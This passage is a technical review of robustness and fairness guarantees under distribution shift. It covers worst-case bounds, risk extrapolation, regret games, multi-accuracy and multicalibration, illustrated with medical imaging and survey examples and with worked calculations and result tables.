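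*On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs in Medical Imaging* (2025) provides the best evidence that fairness can improve at new sites. Aligning a model with human judgement narrowed the gaps by sex and age on outside datasets in 27 of 30 comparisons, and also improved performance there. The comparisons apply five measures to the same three datasets and two patient groupings, so they amount to far fewer than 30 independent tests. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 2024 study as proof that fairness never carries over.

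Large pretrained models still have gaps between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one such model on the Spanish PadChest images, using 48 findings that it could detect reasonably well. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of them, and by more than 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. Nobody had first made the model fair on its original data, so these gaps don't show that fairness failed to transfer.

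### What is particular to medicine

Some of these difficulties are greater in medicine than elsewhere. Which patients a hospital sees depends on who refers them and how early they come, so severity can easily vary within a demographic group. Demographic information can also be medically relevant. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, and Yang and colleagues say a model should then use it to the extent that it matters. Removing it completely, as DANN tries to do, would be a mistake.

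Hospitals often can't check for a gap either. Only two of the six X-ray collections record race. The US Food and Drug Administration also did not require tests on outside data when Yang and colleagues wrote. It had approved 882 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

Unlike a developer preparing for unknown users, a hospital knows where it will use a model and can collect labelled examples there. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, told MIT that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients and, if they have enough data, train their own models.

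## What can be proved about test data outside the training mixtures

A developer who releases a model to unknown users can't test it on their data, as a hospital can with its own patients, and has to rely on theoretical guarantees. The guarantee from robust training covers only test distributions inside the robustness set. Researchers have tried to extend it in several ways, but each extension needs a further assumption to cover data that has no counterpart in training.

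### A bound for partial overlap

When a fraction ε of the test data is new, the test distribution has the form

$$p_{\text{test}} = (1-\varepsilon)\, q + \varepsilon\, r.$$

Here $q$ lies in the robustness set and $r$ can be anything. The bound given earlier for such data, with $R$ the worst-case loss over the set and $M$ the largest possible loss, follows from averaging the losses on the two parts:

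$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{test}}}[\ell] = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_r[\ell] \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)R + \varepsilon M.$$

If a classifier's worst-case error on the training mixtures is 0.10 and a fifth of the test data is new, its test error is at most 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. If its worst-case error is 0.30, the bound is 0.44. No tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the new data, because the classifier may be wrong on every new example.

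The bound also helps when data is present in training but much rarer than at test. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the training data and 24% of the test data, and a CVaR model was trained at α = 0.2, so that the group can make up at most 5% of $q$. A $q$ with exactly 5% from the group can account for 80% of the test data, and additional data from the group accounts for the other 20%. The bound of 0.28 therefore applies. A cruder method is to scale up the guarantee of 0.10 by the ratio of the actual density ratio, 24, to the permitted one, 5, which gives 24/5 × 0.10 = 0.48.

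A model with a smaller upper bound on its test error can still have a larger actual error than another model. Suppose the classifier with a worst-case error of 0.10 was trained with Group DRO and the one with 0.30 was trained with ERM. The familiar part of the test data may be a mixture on which ERM does nearly as well, with an error of 0.12 against 0.10. On the new part, which makes up 20% of the test data, suppose ERM's error is 0.20 and Group DRO's is 0.35, perhaps because Group DRO gave most of its weight to an atypical group. The overall error is then 0.136 for ERM and 0.15 for Group DRO.

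In general, the robust model performs better overall only if (1 − ε) times its advantage on $q$ exceeds ε times its disadvantage on $r$. At ε = 0.2, a 2-point advantage on $q$ is cancelled by an 8-point disadvantage on $r$. Robust training is designed to improve performance only on $q$, the familiar part. On new cameras and hospitals, robust models frequently tie with or lose to ERM, which suggests that performance on $r$ often decides the result.

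The bound is almost uninformative for a language model because log loss has no upper limit. A developer could impose one by mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Every word would then have a probability of at least one in a million, so $M$ would be 13.8 nats. Even then, if the worst-case perplexity inside the set is 43 and a fifth of the words come from new text, the bound on overall perplexity is about 320.

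### Mixtures with negative weights

Protecting against every mixture of the training domains amounts to protecting against the worst single domain, as in Group DRO. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) calls mixing the domains "interpolation". To extrapolate, meaning to prepare for domains more extreme than any in training, a method must protect against a larger set of distributions than these mixtures.

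Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, build such a set by letting the weights fall slightly below zero while still summing to 1. They assume that new domains differ from the training domains in the same ways as the training domains differ from each other, only more so. With $m$ domains, risks (expected losses) $R_e$ and a lowest permitted weight $\lambda_{\min}$, the worst case puts $\lambda_{\min}$ on every domain but the hardest, which gives

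$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e + \lambda_{\min} \sum_e R_e.$$

If two domains have risks of 0.1 and 0.3 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is −0.5, their weights are −0.5 and 1.5, and the extrapolated risk is −0.05 + 0.45 = 0.4. The risk rises by 0.2 from the easier domain to the harder one, and the method allows for a further rise of half that amount, 0.1.

This can reverse the choice of model. A second model, with risks of 0.31 and 0.32, does worse than the first on both training domains, so ERM and Group DRO would both select the first. Risk extrapolation would select the second, because its extrapolated risk is only 0.325. In practice, Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable to add to the training loss a penalty proportional to the variance of the risks across domains.

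They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. Green digits are high 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% at test. A model that uses only colour therefore has errors of 0.2 and 0.1 in training but 0.9 at test. The test domain is an extrapolation of the training domains with weights of 8 and −7, since 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. The variance penalty reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, close to the best possible 75%, while Group DRO reached 22.3% and ERM 17.1%. Some of these figures came from tuning on the test data. On four datasets in DomainBed, where the researchers chose settings using only the training domains, the penalty and ERM performed almost equally, with accuracies of 52.1% and 52.0% on coloured digits.

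The coloured test domain lies outside the mixtures of the two training domains, but the shift to it is still a subpopulation shift. If the training domains are equal in size, digits whose colour does not match their label make up 15% of the training data and 90% of the test data. The density ratio for these digits is 6, so the pooled training data covers the test data at α = 1/6. Group DRO would have protected against this shift if its groups had been the four combinations of colour and label instead of the two domains.

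Like ordinary mixtures, sums with negative weights give a probability of zero to any example that no training domain produces. Negative weights can also make some probabilities negative, which is impossible in a real distribution. With weights of −0.5 and 1.5, a kind of image that makes up 40% of the first domain and 10% of the second gets a probability of −0.05. The extrapolated risk is then not the model's risk on any real data, so a low value does not guarantee that the model will perform well.

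### How causal assumptions could reach new inputs

Krueger and colleagues also prove a result that does extend to new inputs, under strong assumptions. They consider linear systems in which the training domains come from interventions that set an input to a chosen value. The inputs must include all the causes of the outcome, the way these causes produce the outcome must not change, and the outcome must be equally noisy in every domain. If the training data includes three different settings of every input, a linear model with equal risk in all domains must have the true causal coefficients.

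An example with one input variable shows why three settings are needed. Suppose the true relation is $y = 2x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and a model predicts $3x$. Its expected squared error is $x^2 + \sigma^2$, which is the same at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ but larger at $x = 2$. Equal error at two settings therefore doesn't rule out a wrong coefficient, but equal error at three does, because a quadratic takes the same value at most twice. A model with the right coefficient also predicts well at $x = 100$, even if the training data didn't include that value.

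This is much more than a mixture guarantee offers, but it depends on assuming that one linear relation holds everywhere. A second theorem does not assume linearity, but it requires equal risk under every possible intervention, which no finite training set can provide. Krueger and colleagues say this theorem is only meant to give insight. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work showing that objectives of this kind may succeed on linear data under strong conditions, but that this doesn't hold for more complex data.

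Risk extrapolation also works poorly when label noise is unequal. If one hospital's labels are less reliable than another's, the model can have equal risks on both only by doing worse than necessary on the cleaner labels. Krueger and colleagues found that risk extrapolation performed poorly in simulations with such noise, and that invariant risk minimization (IRM) did better.

### Learning over many rounds

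Rosenfeld and colleagues doubted that a single worst-case test is the right way to compare methods, since real test domains are rarely chosen by an enemy. They replaced it with a repeated game. In each round $t$, a player chooses model parameters $\beta_t$. An adversary then chooses weights on the training domains, which define a loss function $f_t$, and the player pays $f_t(\beta_t)$. After $T$ rounds, the player's regret is the total paid minus what the best single model would have paid:

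$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta_t) - \min_\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\beta).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average extra loss per round shrinks to zero. The player learns the whole function $f_t$ after each round and may retrain. In this game, ERM means choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of all losses so far.

Suppose a model has one parameter β, and its losses on two domains are β² and (β − 1)². The adversary alternates between the domains, starting with the first, and the player starts at β = 0.5 and then follows ERM. The best fixed choice is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 per round. The player moves to 0 after the first round and has a loss of 1 in the second, but later choices settle near 0.5. The player's regret is about 1.8 after 100 rounds and 2.9 after 10,000.

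Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee slower growth than this logarithmic rate when the adversary may choose only ordinary mixtures, even if the player knows the training domains in advance. They therefore call ERM minimax-optimal.

The claim concerns only how fast regret grows, so the constants can differ greatly. By their formulas, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee over 100 rounds in the example above is between 0.14 and 5.2. A method could therefore have much lower regret than ERM without contradicting the theorem. The lower limit is higher when the domains' ideal parameters differ more, because the adversary can then force more regret.

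The result is also consistent with Group DRO's large gains on rare groups. Group DRO would choose β = 0.5 in the example, because this limits the worst loss to 0.25. If the adversary played only the first domain, the total loss over 100 rounds would be 25 with this choice and zero with β = 0. ERM would learn to choose β = 0, but its loss would then be 1 if the second domain suddenly appeared. An algorithm can achieve low regret by learning from earlier rounds, but limiting the worst loss in a single round requires caution from the start. A developer with three training hospitals and one chance to get the model right has more use for that caution, and a result about how regret grows over many rounds is of little help in predicting performance at a fourth hospital.

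### Why extrapolation is harder

The results change when the adversary may use slightly negative weights. A mixture of convex losses is convex, so it has no false valleys in which an algorithm could get stuck. Subtracting one convex loss from another can destroy this property. In one of the proofs, the losses are $\beta^2$ and $\beta^4 + \beta^2$, and weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give

$$1.5\,\beta^2 - 0.5\,(\beta^4 + \beta^2) = \beta^2 - 0.5\,\beta^4.$$

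This function rises at first and then falls without limit. If the player chooses a β between −1 and 1, the adversary uses this loss, and a β far outside that range would have had a lower loss. Otherwise, the adversary uses β², and the player's loss is at least 1. Whatever the player does, regret grows in proportion to $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average extra loss will shrink to zero.

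This construction depends on a loss that falls below zero, but squared error on real data is never negative. The adversary is therefore using an impossible test distribution, so real extrapolation may be less difficult than the proof implies.

The problem is still hard against a weaker adversary, who must fix the whole sequence before the game starts. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a fast algorithm with slowly growing regret could also estimate, to within a factor of two, the size of a network's largest set of points with no links between them. That problem is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The losses in this proof stay positive, so the previous objection doesn't apply. By contrast, ERM over ordinary mixtures is a convex problem that standard methods solve efficiently.

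Interpolation and extrapolation differ less in the number of rounds they need. Against the weaker adversary, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. A noisy version of ERM achieves that rate by adding a random linear term to the total loss before minimizing it. This method needs a subroutine for approximately minimizing non-convex functions, which is the computationally hard part. Ignoring constants, the average extra loss after 10,000 rounds is about 0.001 for interpolation and 0.01 for extrapolation, and both approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

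These theorems require a convex set of parameters and strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Many different networks can fit the same training data perfectly, so "the ERM solution" is not a single model, and the theorems can't be used to tell which of these networks will do well on other data. The theorems also assume that each domain's expected loss is known exactly, which ignores the error in estimating it from a small sample.

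Most importantly, every test distribution in the game is a re-weighting of the original domains, so the player may see new combinations of examples but never a new kind of example. ERM is optimal in this game but often fails on real new domains, so Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that re-weighting may be a good model of subpopulation shift but not of new domains in general. Their theorems are therefore weak evidence that ERM is the best choice for a new hospital. They do show that neither mixtures nor extrapolated mixtures give a theoretical reason to expect a better rate from another method.

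### Robustness to shifts in inputs alone

CVaR over whole examples can put its weight on mislabelled ones. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, avoid this by assuming covariate shift. Their robustness set contains every distribution of inputs $Q_0$ that could make up at least a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the training inputs:

$$P_X = \alpha Q_0 + (1-\alpha) Q_1 \quad \text{for some } \alpha \ge \alpha_0.$$

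The worst-case loss over this set is the CVaR of the expected loss at each input, $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid X]$, rather than the CVaR of individual losses. An adversary can therefore select inputs with high expected loss but cannot choose the labels those inputs receive.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of clear photographs, which make up 80% of the data, and on 30% of blurred ones, so its overall error is 14%. Assume that within each kind, the errors come from random mistakes in the labels. For CVaR over whole examples at α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the data can include all the errors, which gives a worst-case error of 0.14/0.2 = 0.70. If only inputs can be re-weighted, the worst case is a test set of only blurred photographs, with an error of 0.30. If a fifth of the test data is also new, the partial-overlap bound is 0.76 when whole examples can be re-weighted and 0.44 when only inputs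 can.

So the smaller set is less conservative and still contains every shift its users care about, if the assumption about labels is right. The two worst cases are the same when the input fully determines the label.

The expected loss at an input is hard to estimate when each input occurs only once. Some inputs can be labeled repeatedly, as when several people label the same photograph, but a patient's outcome can be observed only once. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss changes smoothly, so nearby inputs have similar expected losses. With bounded losses and $d$ input dimensions, they prove that the trained model approaches the best value of a slightly more cautious objective, with an error that shrinks at best like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ in the number of examples $n$. At that rate, halving the error with ten dimensions takes about 2,000 times as much data.

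Their simulations were more encouraging. They trained the method to protect groups of at least 30% of the data, although the real minority was 15%, and its loss was at most 1.2 times that of an ideal model for every group size they tested. With 50 dimensions, it outperformed both ERM and CVaR over whole examples once it had more than 1,000 training examples. The simulated data met the covariate shift assumption by design but not the other two assumptions, because the losses were unbounded and the expected loss jumped at the border between the majority and the minority.

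Hidden causes can make the assumption about labels false. When a model predicts reoffending from the type of crime, for example, income or location may also affect the outcome and differ between groups. Duchi and colleagues allow for this by assuming that knowing the hidden cause would change the expected loss at any input by at most δ. The worst-case loss over groups defined by both inputs and hidden causes is then at most δ higher than the worst-case loss over groups defined by inputs alone. If the worst-case error for inputs alone is 0.30 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.35. δ can't be estimated from the data because nobody has measured the hidden cause.

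Even with this correction, the set contains only inputs that occur in training. Duchi and colleagues use the smoothness assumption only for estimation, but it also suggests a bound for new inputs. Suppose every new input lies within a distance $D$ of a familiar one, labels depend on new inputs in the same way as on familiar ones, and the expected loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then a new input's expected loss exceeds that of its familiar neighbour by at most $LD$. If those neighbours also form a distribution in the robustness set, the partial-overlap bound improves to $R + \varepsilon L D$. With $R = 0.10$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $LD = 0.3$, this gives 0.16 instead of 0.28. As with the balls around groups, this bound depends on having a distance that suits the new data.

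### Using unlabelled data from the new domain

A developer may have images from the new hospital but no diagnoses for them. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such images to fix the distribution of inputs in the robustness set. Only the relation between input and label remains uncertain, and the paper assumes it is a mixture of the relations at the training hospitals.

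Suppose that, among patients whose X-rays look a certain way, 30% have a disease at one training hospital and 60% at another. The method's guarantee covers a new hospital where the figure is between 30% and 60%, but not one where it is 70%. The guarantee also requires the mixing weights on the two hospitals' figures to be the same for every X-ray appearance. This is not generally true even of a real mixture of the two hospitals' patients, because some kinds of X-ray may come mostly from one hospital.

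The inputs at the new hospital don't have to be a mixture of the old ones, so this set includes distributions that Group DRO's doesn't. But the data can't show what the training hospitals' relations would be for an X-ray unlike any in training, so the developer has to trust a model to extend them. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, their method had a lower worst-case risk than Group DRO or ERM at every mix of two sources. However, they measured that risk over their own robustness set, which the method was designed for, so the comparison favours their method.

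### Domains that change in a steady direction

A developer with no data from the new domain may still know the order in which the old ones arose. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Domain Generalization*, study domains that follow a pattern, such as handwritten digits rotated 15 degrees further in each domain. They assume that a single mapping $g$ turns each domain approximately into the next. Applying $g$ to the latest training domain produces synthetic data for the unseen one, which can include rotations that no training image has.

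For a loss that varies within a range of width $G$, they bound the risk on the next domain by

$$R_{\text{next}} \le R_{\text{synthetic}} + c\,G\sqrt{d_{JS}},$$

where $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between the synthetic and the real next domain. The paper's constant is $c = 1/\sqrt{2}$, which is too small under the usual definition of the divergence. Two distributions with no overlap have a divergence of log 2, so the error could rise by at most 0.59, yet a classifier can be right on all of one and wrong on all of the other. A constant of $\sqrt{2}$ is safe. With that constant, a divergence of 0.01 adds 0.14 to the bound on classification error.

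Nobody can measure this divergence before data from the next domain arrives. Wang and colleagues replace it with the average divergence on past domains plus an allowance λ for how much the mapping's accuracy may vary from one domain to another. The definition of λ includes the unseen domain, so past data can make a small value plausible but cannot confirm it. If a hospital's images have changed gradually for ten years and the hospital then buys a new kind of scanner, the earlier images cannot be used to bound the error on the new ones.

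## Predictors calibrated on many subpopulations and used on a new population

The guarantees so far limit a model's loss. Other work aims for predictions that are right on average within many groups. The strongest positive theorem on the subject shows that such predictions stay nearly right on average even in populations nobody anticipated during training, as long as the new population is a re-weighting of the training population.

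### Right on average in every group

Suppose 20% of young people and 40% of old people develop a disease, and the training population is half young and half old. A model that predicts 0.3 for everyone is right on average there. In a new population that is 80% old, the true rate is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the model's prediction is 0.06 too low. A model that predicts 0.2 for the young and 0.4 for the old averages 0.36 in the new population, and is right on average for any other mix of the two age groups.

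Multi-accuracy generalizes this idea. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $f(X)$ the prediction and $\mathcal{C}$ a collection of functions of the input. The predictor is multi-accurate with tolerance τ if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[c(X)\,(Y - f(X))\big]\right| \le \tau \quad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

If $c$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the expectation is the group's average error times its share of the population. For the constant prediction of 0.3, the expectation is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the old and −0.05 for the young, so the model fails at any tolerance below 0.05. Groups may overlap, and $c$ may also take values other than 0 and 1, which act as weights on people.

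Errors within a group can still cancel. Suppose a model predicts 0.2 for half of the old people and 0.6 for the other half, although the true rate in both halves is 0.4. The model is right on average for old people, but it would mislead a doctor who treats everyone with a prediction above 0.5. Multicalibration, which began in 2018 as a fairness requirement, rules this out by requiring predictions to be right on average among the members of each group who receive the same prediction.

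The true probability of the outcome given the input satisfies both requirements for any collection of groups. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024) see this as an advantage over DRO, since a DRO model may move away from the true value to guard against the worst case. Their paper, *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, applies multi-accuracy to estimates of how much a treatment helps different patients.

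### Finding a biased group and correcting it

A simple loop can make an existing model multi-accurate. It searches the collection for a function $c$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[c(X)(Y - f(X))] > \tau$ and changes the predictions to

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + \eta\, c(x),$$

cutting off any value below 0 or above 1. The loop stops when it finds no such function. The collection contains $-c$ along with every $c$, so the loop also corrects predictions that are too high.

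Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, prove that a general version of this loop always ends. For ordinary predictions, the reason is that each correction lowers the mean squared error. If the average of $c(X)^2$ is at most $B$, a step of size η = τ/B lowers the error by at least

$$2\eta\tau - \eta^2 B = \frac{\tau^2}{B}.$$

The mean squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below zero, so the loop makes at most $B/\tau^2$ corrections. For group indicators and a tolerance of 0.01, that limit is 10,000.

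In the age example, the corrections finish much sooner with a larger step. The old group's violation is 0.05 and its share is 0.5, so a step of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 raises the prediction for old people from 0.3 to 0.4 in one correction. A second correction lowers the prediction for young people to 0.2.

Finding the biased groups is the hard part, because a computer can check a short list of groups one by one but not every group that a decision tree could define. In practice, the search consists of fitting a regression model to the current errors, which can miss a biased group.

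### Why the errors cancel in a new population

Suppose a health agency has outcomes for one population and wants to estimate the average outcome in another, where it knows only people's characteristics. Statisticians often use propensity scoring. They estimate the density ratio between the two populations and re-weight the people with known outcomes by that ratio. They have to repeat this process for every new population.

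Kim, Kern and colleagues proved in *Universal adaptability* (2022) that a single predictor can estimate averages for many populations nearly as well as propensity scoring. The agency trains the predictor on the first population only, then averages its predictions over the people in any other. Kim and colleagues call the predictor universally adaptable if the error of this average never exceeds that of propensity scoring by more than a small amount β.

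The proof is short. Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio, and assume covariate shift, so that the relation between input and outcome is the same in both populations. The average error in the new population is then a weighted average error in the old one, and any audited function $c$ splits it in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y - f(X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[c(X)(Y - f(X))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(w(X) - c(X))(Y - f(X))\big].$$

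Multi-accuracy limits the first term to τ. In the second, $Y - f(X)$ lies between −1 and 1, so

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y - f(X)]\,\big| \le \tau + \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\,|w(X) - c(X)|.$$

The error is therefore small in every population whose density ratio is close to an audited function. In the published theorem, β is the same sum, with $c$ as the weights that propensity scoring would use. The argument above is slightly stronger because it bounds the predictor's whole error, not just its excess over propensity scoring.

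The density ratio can also be a combination of audited functions. In the age example, it is 0.4 for the young and 1.6 for the old. Weighted by these values, the constant model's two violations add up to 0.4 × (−0.05) + 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.06, which is the error found earlier. If a model is multi-accurate on both groups with a tolerance of 0.01, this weighted sum is at most 0.02, even if nobody knew in advance that the new population would be 80% old.

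Large density ratios weaken the guarantee, as they do for DRO. If the new population consists entirely of a group that made up 1% of the old one, the ratio for that group is 100, so the bound is 100τ.

The theorem concerns averages, so its guarantee is weaker than a bound on loss. The model that predicts 0.2 and 0.4 satisfies it perfectly, but its predictions don't distinguish the old people who will fall ill from those who won't. This is enough for planning hospital beds but not for treating patients. Deng and colleagues extend the approach to squared error on the new population, but the audited collection must then be built from a set of functions that includes a good approximation of the true probability.

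*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that a multicalibrated predictor has nearly the lowest possible squared error under covariate shift, if the collection of subpopulations is rich enough. For a predictor with ten possible values to come within 0.03 of the lowest possible error, the theorem requires a squared calibration error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small to verify with any realistic dataset. Real predictors may do well with much larger calibration errors, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

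### Death rates in two health surveys

Kim and colleagues tested universal adaptability on two surveys of American households, using death records to identify who had died within 15 years. The source survey had 20,050 adults and the target survey had 19,738. People aged 75 or over made up 13.7% of the source survey and 6.8% of the target survey, while white people made up 42.6% and 75.8%. The 15-year death rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target survey.

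The researchers trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict death using characteristics such as age, income, smoking and health. They then corrected it with the loop, using a linear regression to search for groups on which its predictions were biased. The table gives the absolute error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points. The last column is the average error across twelve groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity.

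| Method | Everyone | White | Hispanic | Aged 18–24 | Aged 75+ | Mean of 12 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source survey's own rate | 10.10 | 18.55 | 8.20 | 1.57 | 4.22 | 6.50 |
| Propensity scoring | 2.37 | 3.53 | 1.73 | 0.00 | 3.53 | 2.02 |
| Propensity scoring, separately by group | – | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 2.85 | 1.66 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 1.03 | 2.91 | 6.03 | 0.51 | 2.14 |
| Random forest, corrected | 0.52 | 0.69 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.19 | 1.11 |

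The ordinary forest removed most of the 10-point error for the whole population because it accounted for age and health. The correction then halved the average error across groups and reduced the error in all of the 12 groups except people aged 75 or over. The corrected forest also had a lower average error than propensity scoring, even though propensity scoring used the target survey to estimate its weights.

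The paper's results table gives no margins of error, and some groups are small. About 310 people in the source survey belonged to the "other" ethnic category, so chance alone could move that group's rate by around 2 points. Both surveys also sampled American adults in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so almost everyone in the target survey probably had a counterpart in the source. The experiment is a good test of re-weighting, but it doesn't test how well the predictors work on kinds of people missing from the source survey.

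### What the guarantee leaves unprotected

The density ratio must be finite, a condition Kern and colleagues state. Suppose the training population in the age example had only adults, and 10% of the new population are children with a disease rate of 0.05. Auditing never checks the predictions for children. If the model treats them as young adults and predicts 0.2, it adds 0.015 to the average error. If it predicts 1, it adds 0.095. As with the partial-overlap bound, the added error can be almost as large as the unfamiliar fraction of the population.

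The relation between input and outcome must also stay the same. If old people in the new population have a rate of 0.5 because their medical care is worse, the true average is 0.44, but the model still predicts 0.36. The training data contains no sign of this error.

Finally, the audited functions have to capture the shift. Suppose half of the old people in training smoke, and the disease rate is 0.6 for old smokers and 0.2 for old non-smokers. A prediction of 0.4 for all old people is right for the group as a whole. If the new population is 80% old and none of its old people smoke, the true rate among them is 0.2. The model then overestimates the rate for the whole population by 0.16, assuming its predictions for young people are right. Auditing old smokers and old non-smokers separately would have prevented this error.

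A second experiment by Kim and colleagues shows the same problem on real data. They used 31,319 online interviews to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 US midterm election, and created target populations by exaggerating the differences between those interviews and higher-quality surveys. When a logistic formula generated the shift, a forest corrected by linear regression had low error even under extreme shifts. A forest corrected by decision trees had considerable error on those shifts, but did well when a decision tree generated the shift.

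Within these limits, multi-accuracy covers more re-weightings than Group DRO. Suppose the audited groups are the whole population and smokers, who make up a quarter of it. Group DRO with these two groups covers populations with more smokers but not those with fewer. A population without smokers has a density ratio of 4/3 for nonsmokers and 0 for smokers. This ratio is 4/3 times the indicator of the whole population minus 4/3 times the indicator of smokers, so multi-accuracy bounds the average error there by 8τ/3. The negative coefficient is allowed because the density ratio itself is never negative.

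### Which re-weightings the correction loop covers

The loop can protect more groups than it searches directly. Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration Boosting* that if the loop runs to its limit, the predictions are right on average for every sum of the functions in its search collection, and for everything such sums can approximate. This adds only combinations of the original groups when the collection is a fixed list of non-overlapping groups, but it adds much more when the collection is small decision trees, because sums of many small trees can approximate very complicated patterns.

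In practice, a run stops early, and the guarantee then depends on how well the search finds large violations. If each search finds a violation at least κ times as large as the worst one, the remaining violations are at most about 2τ/κ, with each function scaled to a standard size. For κ = 1/10, that bound is about 20τ.

Stopping early is also necessary, because too many corrections fit the noise in the data. In simulations, Ye and Li found that the best total amount of correction was nearly the same whatever the size of each step, and grew with the amount of data. They also found that dividing the data into more groups improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall squared error, particularly when the groups became small. Although the true probability satisfies every requirement at once, a model estimated from limited data may have to give up some accuracy for calibration.

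The simulation results are consistent with the theory about what to audit. Ye and Li tested corrected models on groups with curved boundaries and on re-weighted populations that they had not specified during training. Searches with decision trees reduced bias and squared error substantially, while searches that could only shift predictions by a constant or fit a straight line helped much less. When Ye and Li withheld the variables that defined the demographic groups, no search reduced the groups' bias by much. They recommend auditing the expected groups if these are known, and otherwise using a flexible search such as decision trees. All of the data was simulated and satisfied covariate shift.

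### When the relation between input and label changes

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration beyond covariate shift by letting the audited functions depend on the label as well as the input. If the same input leads to different outcomes in different places, the density ratio depends on both. For every audited function $h$ and every predicted value $v$, they require

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[h(X,Y)\,(Y - v) \mid f(X) = v\big] = 0.$$

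Suppose the training data comes from several domains, and $h$ is the density ratio between one of them and the pooled data. The condition then requires that, among that domain's examples with a prediction of $v$, the average label is $v$, so a prediction of 0.3 must correspond to a 30% rate in every domain. Wu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to invariant prediction, the aim of IRM, in which a single final predictor is best for every domain.

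Krueger and colleagues tested risk extrapolation on coloured digits whose colour predicts the label better in one training domain than in the other. No single prediction based on colour is therefore calibrated in both domains, but one based on shape can be. The test domain is an extrapolation of the two, with weights of 8 and −7, so a predictor with no calibration error in either training domain has none there. Wu and colleagues prove the general result that a predictor multicalibrated for a set of functions is also multicalibrated for their sums and differences. Small calibration errors can grow, however, by a factor of up to 15 in this example.

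When the relation between input and label differs between domains, the best predictor for the pooled data usually fails the requirement for this protection. If the collection includes the label itself as a function, only a perfect predictor passes. With other collections, a useless predictor can pass. For example, a constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated in every domain if half of the digits in each domain are high.

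To find a predictor that is both calibrated and useful, Wu and colleagues start from an ordinary model and group the training examples by predicted value. Within each group, they fit a linear regression of the labels on the audited functions. They then retrain the model to predict the fitted values from the inputs alone, and repeat. They prove that the result is multicalibrated if the procedure converges, but for functions that involve labels, they prove convergence only for normally distributed data.

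The experiments test the method on two datasets with several training domains. The first task is to predict a person's income, with test data from occupations absent from training. The second dataset is PovertyMap, with test data from new countries. The table shows results for models chosen by average performance on data from the training domains, with the spread between runs in parentheses. CLOvE is an earlier method that also aims for calibration in every domain. The last row shows results for ERM trained on data from the target domain.

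| Method | Income: error (lower is better) | PovertyMap: worse of the urban and rural correlations |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 (0.009) | 0.48 (0.06) |
| Group DRO | 0.481 (0.035) | 0.38 (0.15) |
| IRM | 0.466 (0.002) | 0.38 (0.07) |
| CLOvE | 0.455 (0.005) | 0.46 (0.09) |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.428 (0.009) | 0.50 (0.07) |
| ERM trained on the target | 0.332 (0.001) | 0.71 (0.05) |

On the income dataset, the new method closed 38% of the gap between ERM and a model trained on the target, an improvement well beyond the variation between runs. On PovertyMap, its advantage over ERM was much smaller than the variation between runs. A third dataset, on a ship's power consumption, had no domain labels, so Wu and colleagues built the audited functions from the examples that an ordinary model predicted badly. The new method's error was 1.61, compared with 1.92 for ERM and 1.69 for CVaR,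 but each figure varied by about 0.2 between runs.

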